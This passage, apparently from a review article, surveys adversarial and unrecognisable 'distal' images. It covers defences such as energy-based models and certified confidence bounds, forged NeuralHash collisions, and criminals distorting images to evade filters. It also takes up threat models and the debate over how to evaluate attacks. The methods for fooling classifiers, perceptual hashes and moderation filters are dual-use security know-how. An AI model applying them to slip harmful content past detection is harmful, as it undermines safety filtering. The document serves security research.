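The first term penalises differences between the drawing and the image, and the second penalises unusual codes. An image scores well only if it is close to something the decoder can draw.

Low scores alone don't prevent high confidence, because softmax only compares them. Static might be a terrible match for every digit but a slightly less terrible match for a 1. Schott and colleagues therefore added a constant $\eta$ to every class:

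$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_k}+\eta}{\sum_j \left(e^{\alpha \ell_j}+\eta\right)}.$$

Suppose a typical image of a 1 has $e^{\alpha\ell} = 1$ for its own class and almost 0 for the others. Setting $\eta = 0.0125$ gives a confidence of 90%, the target median for real digits. If an image of static has $e^{\alpha\ell} = 10^{-6}$ for class 1 and $10^{-9}$ for each other class, the confidence in class 1 would be 99.1% without $\eta$ but is 10.0% with it, because $\eta$ is far larger than any of these values.

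In the MNIST distal test described earlier, the gradient search failed on this model. But Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the model's structure blocks normal gradient calculation, which might give it an unfair advantage. The failed search is therefore not strong evidence.

The formula for the score is a better reason to expect resistance. If the closest drawing by decoder $k$ is at distance $d_k$ from the image, the score can't exceed $-d_k^2/2\sigma^2$, however the attacker searches. An image far from everything the decoders can draw must therefore get nearly even confidence, much as with the RBF networks described earlier. A decoder might still be able to draw things that people wouldn't recognise as its digit.

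The researchers tried the constant $\eta$ in ordinary networks, and it made no difference to unrecognisable images. This makes sense if the attack raises the target class's score so much that a small constant no longer matters.

Analysis by synthesis was 99.0% accurate on MNIST, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary convolutional network. But a preliminary version reached only 54% on CIFAR-10. The method also runs a separate search for each class, so it would be very slow with 1,000 classes.

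### Using the classifier itself as a generative model

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, avoid separate decoders by using information that softmax discards. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so their overall level is free to represent something else. In a joint energy-based model (JEM), it represents how likely the image is:

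$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)} - \log Z.$$

The constant $Z$ is a sum over all possible images, so nobody can compute it, but it is the same for every image and cancels when we compare two of them. The *energy* is the negative of the first term, so likely images have low energy.

Each training step combines ordinary classification with a generative part:

1. Take an image that the model generated earlier or, 5% of the time, fresh noise.
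2. Move it through 20 small gradient steps that raise $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, adding a little random noise each time.
3. Adjust the weights to raise this quantity for real images and lower it for the generated one.

The first two steps closely resemble a distal attack. If static gets high scores, the search tends to find it, and training then lowers those scores. JEM therefore does something like the retraining by Nguyen and colleagues, but at every training step instead of once per round.

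Grathwohl and colleagues ran a distal test on CIFAR-10, optimising noise until each model was 90% confident that it showed a car. The images for the ordinary network still looked like static. Those for a network adversarially trained against changes of $L_2$ size 0.5 had some structure but looked unrealistic, while those for JEM had visible features of cars. The researchers published only example images for this one class and did not report how often people recognised them.

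JEM was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Most of the gap came from removing a normalisation step, which on its own reduced the standard network's accuracy to 93.6%.

The likelihood was a poor detector of unfamiliar photographs. The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, JEM's likelihood scored 0.67, while an ordinary network's confidence scored 0.93. Glow, another generative model, scored 0.05 because it nearly always assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on. Training a model to estimate how likely images are therefore doesn't guarantee that it will assign low likelihoods to unfamiliar ones.

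Training was the main obstacle to using JEM on larger problems. Each of the 20 sampling steps takes about as much computation as a normal training step, and Grathwohl and colleagues report that training regularly diverged and they had to restart it with different settings. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) explains that taking fewer sampling steps saves time but makes training diverge. It was also hard to tell whether the model was learning, since nobody could compute its actual likelihoods.

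Later work has combined energy-based models with adversarial training. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) does this for CLIP, and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) trains one model on ordinary, generated and adversarial images together. Basic questions about sampling remain open on small images, and *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models on CIFAR-10* (2026) still uses CIFAR-10, the dataset from the original experiments.

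### Guaranteed low confidence

The evidence for the defences so far is mainly that attacks on them have failed, and a stronger attack might succeed. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead prove an upper limit on the network's confidence everywhere within a small distance of a given image.

Their method, GOOD, tracks the range of values that each unit in the network could take. Suppose a unit computes $2a - 3b$, and both $a$ and $b$ can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between −1 and 0, so after a ReLU it is exactly 0. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper bound $\overline{z_k - z_l}$ on the gap between any two scores, and therefore on the confidence:

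$$\max_k p_k \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-\overline{(z_k - z_l)}}}.$$

With ten classes and a bound of 1 on every gap between different classes, no class can get a probability above 23.2%. The bound can be too high, because the calculation ignores dependencies between units, but it can't be too low.

During training, GOOD reduces the largest of these gaps, $m$, for photographs outside the classes by minimizing the loss $\log(m^2/2 + 1)$. The logarithm keeps the loss manageable early in training, when $m$ can be very large. The photographs came from a collection of 50 million small images.

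One example used a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. A network trained with Outlier Exposure, a standard method that teaches low confidence on unfamiliar photographs, gave low confidence on the original photograph but became overconfident when an attacker changed each pixel value by up to 0.01. GOOD guaranteed that no such change could raise its confidence in any class above 22.7%.

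Applying the guarantee to every unfamiliar photograph also made the CIFAR-10 network less confident on ordinary photographs, partly because the supposedly unfamiliar ones included objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore enforced the guarantee only on the easiest part of each batch, such as 80%, and report almost no loss of accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines similar guarantees with a network whose confidence is certain to decrease far from the training data, which also removes the problem described by the ReLU theorem.

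A change of 0.01 is only about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255, and each guarantee covers the region around one image. Someone making a distal image can choose any point in the space of images, and nearly all of that space is outside the regions anyone has checked.

### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

Several detectors that looked strong failed once researchers attacked them directly. In 2020, attacks by Stutz and colleagues pushed the error of two detectors from 2018, LID and MAHA, above 94% on perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs. Schott and colleagues list four defences that used a generative model to move an image closer to natural images before classifying it, and report that later work found all four ineffective. One reason is that the classifier behind the generative model was still as easy to fool as before.

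The problem remains open. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images both greatly reduce detection accuracy, and proposes another form of adversarial training. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes leading detectors as still highly susceptible to attack.

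Their own detector, ROSS, needs no retraining. It adds random noise to an image several times, scores each copy with an existing detector, and calculates the median score $m$ and the typical deviation from it, $d$. Unfamiliar images tend to have less stable scores, so ROSS combines the two as

$$S = \min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right),$$

where $S_{95}$ is a level that 95% of familiar images exceed. An image gets a bonus for stability only if its median score is already above that level. Otherwise, a strange image with a low but steady score would benefit as well.

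Stoica and colleagues tested attacks in both directions, since an attacker may want to get a strange image accepted or an ordinary one rejected. They report that two earlier detectors each resisted attacks in only one direction, and that ROSS improved on previous methods by up to 40 AUROC points (on a scale of 0 to 100).

They also argue that ROSS inherently resists gradient-based attacks because it doesn't use gradients itself. That argument is weak, because an attacker can average the gradient over many noisy copies, as Grathwohl and colleagues did when they attacked their own randomised defence, or use a search that needs no gradients, like SPOOF. An image optimised this way could have the high, stable score that ROSS rewards.

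Most of these tests also start from real photographs of unfamiliar things and change them slightly. They show whether a small change can get an unfamiliar photograph past the detector, but they don't search freely for any image the detector will accept.

### What rejection costs

Most of the methods above had little effect on accuracy, but a threshold always rejects some good images. A threshold that rejects 1% of correctly classified images rejects 10,000 in every million. If ten of the million are distal and the detector catches them all, 99.9% of the images it rejects are still ordinary.

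A stricter threshold rejects more of the strange images and more of the ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues also tried thresholds that reject 2% and 5% of correctly classified images, and found only slightly better results against attacks.

At 5%, detectors can still miss many unfamiliar images. Stoica and colleagues report that the median score alone, one of the two components of ROSS, accepted 54% of them on average over six datasets, with no attacker involved.

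Some methods also take more computing time. ROSS runs the network once for every noisy copy, and analysis by synthesis searches for a code for every class.

### Images that look normal

Rejection works best when the attacker's image differs from ordinary images in a way the detector can measure. A small perturbation leaves a real photograph nearly unchanged. In the experiments by Hein and colleagues, an ACET network on CIFAR-10 accepted 0.8% of the optimised noise images but 59.0% of adversarially altered test photographs, at a threshold that kept 95% of ordinary ones. CCAT likewise accepted no distal images but had a 68.4% error on perturbed photographs.

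Images from a generator may be even harder to reject. Song and colleagues' attack searches for digits that are typical of a generator's output and look normal to human judges. A detector that scores images by likelihood probably won't reject them, because they resemble its training data.

As with the recoloured bird in the previous section, the classifier should label these images correctly rather than reject them. But training for one kind of change often doesn't help with another. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) compared defences on CIFAR-100 against small pixel changes and against a colour-changing attack called ACE. One existing defence was 25.5% accurate under the pixel attack but 2.9% under ACE, while another scored 4.7% and 30.3%.

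Xie and colleagues argue that the two goals pull the network's weights in different directions, since pixel attacks mostly alter fine detail and colour attacks alter broad areas. Their defence predicts the type of attack, then sends the image through a part of the network trained for that type. It had the most balanced results but still misclassified most images in both tests, with 13.6% accuracy under the pixel attack and 37.4% under ACE.

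## Are unrestricted adversarial images a real threat?

Recognisable images that get past automatic filters are already a real threat because criminals use them, though mostly with crude, visible distortions instead of optimised ones. Distal images are less clearly a threat. Researchers have built several attacks in the laboratory, but a distal image helps an attacker only if nobody looks at it and a real picture wouldn't be easier to use.

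### What the attacker may submit

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and may do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five classes of attacker by what they may submit. The last column places the kinds of image described earlier:

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example | Images that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | None found | Photographs with a very small norm bound |
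| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Edited photographs |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor in disguise passing both cameras and guards | Realistic generated images |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries certain content | Spam with its message inside an image | Any recognisable image with that content |
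| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Distal images and all the others |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the first class, and found none. A less noticeable change often helps an attacker, since it can keep the attack undiscovered for longer, but an attacker who can't manage one will usually settle for a more visible change. In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border.

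Distal images fit only the last class, because they look like static rather than a real photograph and carry no content. Whether an attacker belongs in that class can depend on who else is present. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a sound that makes a voice assistant unlock a door. The attacker can use any noise that works unless somebody is in the room, in which case the sound has to seem innocent.

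### When is a picture of nothing useful?

Even an attacker who can submit any image often has no reason to use a distal one. If no person is looking, the easiest way to make a classifier answer "dog" is to submit a photograph of a dog. An attacker who only wants the model to make a mistake can try ordinary pictures until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*, and every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to it. They also collected pictures that people with no apparent expertise had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs. The pictures showed everyday objects, including a traffic cone.

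A distal image is more useful when the attacker doesn't have the real thing. Freiberger and colleagues describe earlier work by Bontrager and colleagues on synthetic "master prints", each of which matches many people's fingerprints. If one such print matched 1% of people, a thief with 1,000 stolen phones could unlock about ten without knowing who the owners were. But the master prints came from a generator made for fingerprints, so they presumably look like fingerprints and are not distal in the strict sense. Both kinds of image exploit the fact that nobody checks the scanner's decision.

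Face recognition on a phone is similar, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, Apple's version uses a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as a picture. A flat image of static has no face-like depth, so fooling the image classifier alone wouldn't be enough.

A distal image can also match many things at once, which no real picture does. Freiberger and colleagues warn that somebody could add one of their CLIP images to a searchable collection and have it appear first for a wide range of search terms. They suggest censorship, marketing and disrupting the service as motives. An image that looks like static could work for censorship or disruption, since it pushes other pictures down the results. It would be a poor advertisement because people look at search results, so a marketer would want one of the recognisable versions, which start from a photograph.

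Attackers could also target CLIP's similarity score, which developers use to judge how well a picture matches a description, often without asking people. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raised an image's average score on ten painting titles to about 0.66, while a well-matched picture usually gets about 0.3. If a contest or a data filter relied on this score alone, such an image could beat images that weren't optimized for it.

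The same experiments produced a simple defence. Converting the images to greyscale made their scores drop sharply, and a detector based on that drop was 91% accurate. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew about the detector would struggle to keep the score high in both colour and greyscale. Detectors that looked strong have previously failed against attackers who knew about them, so this argument needs a direct test.

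The fingerprint, search and scoring results are all laboratory demonstrations. The dispute over NeuralHash is probably the closest this kind of attack has come to a major product.

### Forged matches in Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photographs that people upload to iCloud. The system would compare a short code for each photograph with a database of codes for known illegal images (Apple, 2021, *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*). An algorithm called NeuralHash computes the code by using a neural network to turn the photograph into 128 numbers, then applying 96 yes-or-no tests to those numbers to produce a 96-bit code. Resized or cropped copies of a photograph should get the same code, and unrelated pictures should get different ones.

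Researchers call it a *collision* when two unrelated images share a code. For an attacker, the code of an illegal image plays the same role as a target class. The attacker wants an innocent image to match that code, which submitting the illegal image itself would not achieve.

A developer soon extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's phone software, and another person used it to produce a collision, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version Used for CSAM Detection* (2021). In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) then used 20,580 pictures of dogs in place of the illegal images and tried to alter 10,000 ordinary photographs so that each had the same hash as one of the dog pictures. They succeeded with 90.8% of the photographs.

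Most of the altered photographs still looked much like the originals, though many had patches of odd colour. The largest change to any pixel value averaged about 40 steps out of 255, more than twice the usual bound of 16. The images were therefore recognisable rather than distal, but the system would be vulnerable to both kinds in the same way.

Struppek and colleagues feared that someone could frame innocent people or overwhelm the system with false alarms. Apple had planned several safeguards:

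- The system would reveal nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches.
- A second hashing algorithm, which Apple kept private, would check the matches on Apple's servers.
- Human reviewers would look at a low-resolution copy of each matching image before Apple reported anyone.

The first safeguard works much better against accidental matches than against attackers. In Apple's tests, 3 of 100 million ordinary photographs matched by accident, but Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of a million photographs would have one accidental match on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about $10^{-33}$. This calculation assumes that the matches are accidental and independent. An attacker who can make one collision can make 30, so the threshold adds work but doesn't make the attack nearly impossible.

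An attacker would still need to know which codes to copy, and to get the images into the victim's photo library. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) lists these as serious obstacles. The database was secret, although Educated Guesswork, a security blog, points out that secrecy wouldn't protect every entry.

The second algorithm is a better safeguard because it forces the attacker to rely on transfer to a system they can't inspect. Roboflow, a computer vision company, tried something similar by running a colliding pair through CLIP. CLIP associated the real picture with words about dogs and the synthetic one with words such as "generated". CLIP is easy to fool, so an attacker who knew about this check could try to fool both models at once. That should be harder than fooling one, especially if the second model is private.

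Human review would probably stop most false accusations, since a picture of static or a protest march is obviously not an abuse image. A security researcher quoted by 9to5Mac argued that an attacker could only annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images until Apple filtered them out.

Review helps much less if the people running the system are abusing it. Struppek and colleagues imagine a government that alters popular political images to match codes in the database, spreads them online and uses the matches to identify its opponents. The images would have to stay recognisable, because opponents wouldn't save images that looked like static. Apple's answer to this kind of abuse was to include only codes supplied by at least two child safety organisations in different jurisdictions.

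### Getting content past a filter

Attackers who want to advertise to people or deceive them need images that get past a filter but are still clear to people. The best evidence of real abuse involves these attackers.

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied sexual images that criminals used to advertise illegal products and services on the Chinese platforms Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. The advertisers had distorted the images, for example with noise and blur, to evade automatic detectors of explicit content. The distortions were easy to see but left enough of the picture visible to attract customers.

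The researchers searched about 4.04 million images for pictures that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs contact details, and then checked the area around each person separately for explicit content. They kept only images that at least one of four widely used detectors had missed. This left more than 4,000 images, about 0.1% of the total. One campaign used 1,325 of them. More than 3,500 accounts had posted the images, and 1,676 of these accounts belonged to legitimate users before criminals took them over.

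All four detectors missed 35.6% of the images. This overstates their failure rate, because the researchers had already excluded every image that all four caught. But their search tool found only 85% of such images in its evaluation, so the platforms probably hosted more than the study counted. Criminals were using such images at scale, without the optimised changes that most research examines.

Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, also have to fool both a detector and a person. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) obtained about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

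Do such pages still fool people? Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, asked 470 participants to judge screenshots of real and fake pages. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw pages that had evaded a detector, some from the laboratory and some that real phishers had made:

| Type of phishing page | How often people recognised it as phishing |
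|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered in the laboratory: extra images, new background or visible password | 50–56% |
| Altered in the laboratory: added typing errors | 85% |
| Made by real phishers and missed by a commercial detector | 63% |

Three of the four laboratory changes fooled the detector without making people significantly more suspicious. People also rarely noticed what had changed. Only 4% of the comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background, even though it altered a large part of the picture. A few typos, which change very few pixels, were much easier to spot.

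The real phishers' pages were somewhat less convincing than ordinary ones. The changes that evaded the detector may have caused this, but the two sets also came from different years and different phishers, so the cause is unclear. All the participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more careful than they would be in everyday life.

A less convincing phishing page can still fool more people if it gets past a detector. The detector that Yuan, Hao and colleagues built catches 98% of ordinary phishing pages. If a phisher sends ordinary pages to 1,000 people, about 20 will see one and about 10 will believe it. If the phisher instead sends pages with typing errors that all get past the detector, 15% of people, or 150, will believe them. This calculation assumes that every altered page gets through, which was true in the study only because the researchers had selected those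 that did. Still, this is why criminals may not care whether an image looks untouched.

### Cheaper methods and extra checks

The main argument against optimised images being a serious threat is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Researchers often give the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle a missing sign anyway.

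Apruzzese and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimisation. Most research counts queries, and so misses the attackers' time, which is an important part of their effort. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

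A real system also includes more than a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning. The first layers block attacks that come in large numbers, including repeated queries meant to learn about the system. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so attackers may not know which of their actions it reacted to. SPOOF would be very hard to run against such a system because it needs 50,000 exact confidence values for each image.

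An attacker can avoid querying the target model by relying on transfer, but success is then uncertain. In the ImageNet test of distal images, the success rate ranged from 6% to 66%. Published success rates for query-based attacks may be too optimistic. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that papers have reported over 95% success with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that such attacks work less well on commercial cloud services.

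How much this uncertainty protects a system depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose each image has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who can try 22 images has a 90% chance that at least one works. If the system blocks the account after one failure, the chance stays at 10%. Gilmer and colleagues similarly note that a social media site might ban someone the first time they upload a forbidden image.

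Evidence that attackers use optimised images is also scarce. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that others had described as real, many from a catalogue maintained by the research organisation MITRE. Academics had carried out several of these attacks, sometimes on a real product, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that nobody had concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. But that paper is about computer network intrusions and cites Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence about images.

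The lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a victim who finds a misclassified image usually can't tell how someone made it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Their phishing sample is also limited because it contained pages that the detector classified with low confidence, whereas a well-optimised attack would produce a wrong classification with high confidence. The most successful attacks would therefore have been the least likely to appear in the sample.

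The finding about gradients also doesn't cover every attack on the classifiers described earlier. Evolutionary searches and SPOOF use no gradients, and an attacker can reuse an image that someone else optimised. In a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not optimising an adversarial example. If someone built and shared such a tool, the cost argument would become much weaker.

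### An error worth studying without an attacker

Some researchers see adversarial images mainly as a way to find out what a model has failed to learn. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three common reasons to study them, and defending against an attacker is only one. Another is to measure progress. A model can exceed human accuracy on ordinary test images and still do worse than an uninformed person would on adversarial ones, so accuracy on ordinary images doesn't fully measure how well the model has learned the task.

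This view applies especially to distal images. A classifier that is 99% confident about static is faulty whether or not anyone can exploit it, and the fault matters to any system that uses confidence to decide when a person should review an input. Unfamiliar inputs are also common when nobody has optimised them. The security company's detector had low confidence on thousands of phishing pages in a single month, mostly because they were unlike its training data. The low confidence was useful because experts then reviewed the pages by hand. If the detector had been confident about them, they would have passed through without review.

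Optimised images are an extreme test, and a model that passes it may still do badly on ordinary unfamiliar images. The training method ACET, for example, helped with optimised noise but not with unfamiliar photographs that resembled the training data. Developers who mainly care about unusual photographs should therefore include them in their tests.

Gilmer and colleagues recommend also presenting much of the work on small perturbations as research on machine learning rather than security. They add that errors found by optimisation are still errors and are worth removing if possible.

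### Measurable rules or realistic ones?

Much research assumes that attackers stay within a norm bound, even if few of them need to. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that made this assumption. A bound makes results easy to compare, because every attacker has the same limit and the original photograph supplies the true label. Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's who helped to introduce the norm-bounded test, intended it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to more realistic ones.

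So far, defences against small perturbations have mostly failed to protect against less restricted changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, by letting an attacker change the background by any amount but not the digit. The defended network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits remained easy to read. In a second test, they drew a line across each digit in a random direction. Half of the time, they needed no more than six tries to find a line that caused an error.

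The simple rule has not led to reliable measurements either. Finding the worst change within a bound is computationally very hard in general, so researchers use approximate searches, and a weak search can make a defence look stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues list 18 defences that later work found to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

The co-authors disagree about what to measure instead. Most argue that a defence which makes more mistakes on ordinary images should count as less secure, since an attacker can use those mistakes. Goodfellow replies that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them to other models. Distal images are a good example, because a search quickly finds ones that random sampling would almost never find.

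For Goodfellow, the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by $L$ points and raises it on attacked images by $G$ points, it pays off when the share of attacked images is greater than

$$\frac{L}{L+G},$$

assuming that all mistakes are equally costly. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defence paid off only if at least 7.1% of the images were attacks, and another was never the best choice.

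That share is high compared with the distorted advertisements that Yuan, Tang and colleagues found, which made up about 0.1% of the images they searched. If attacks were that rare, the defence with the 7.1% threshold would be worthwhile only if missing an attack were about 76 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. The two percentages come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but a ratio of 76 isn't absurd for an image that could cause serious harm.

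More realistic rules for attackers also create problems. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate as the field has moved from image classifiers to large language models. With a norm bound, researchers can at least say exactly what counts as an attack and whether it succeeded. A secure system must still resist small changes, because an attacker with more freedom can also make them, but resisting them isn't enough to make it secure.

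Research on attacking language models usually allows any input, and an attack succeeds if the model produces something harmful, which has no precise definition. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but that model can make mistakes or be attacked itself. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score without being secure. Evaluating unrestricted image attacks is difficult for the same reason whenever researchers use an automatic score instead of people to decide whether an image has kept its label.

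Rando and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that the field is finally working on real security problems after years of studying an artificial one. They accept that demonstrating an attack can be valuable when the harm is clear, even if nobody can measure it exactly. For scientific progress, however, they prefer narrow, well-defined problems. They warn that even the problem of small image perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and they see little hope of solving the harder problem if researchers can't solve this simpler one.

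Distal images are in one respect easier to evaluate than other unrestricted images, because the right answer is always low confidence and people don't have to agree on a label. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers needed a bound because the right answer usually depends on the image, so turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. But the search space for distal images is large, so when an attack fails to find one, the model may be robust or the attacker may have searched in the wrong place.

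As a compromise for recognisable images, Gilmer and colleagues suggest that researchers could define several families of changes that preserve an image's content, such as new backgrounds, added lines or different colours. They could then train a model on some families and test it on the rest. This would show whether a defence works against types of change it wasn't trained on, without people having to judge every image, though it wouldn't measure the worst that a determined attacker could do.
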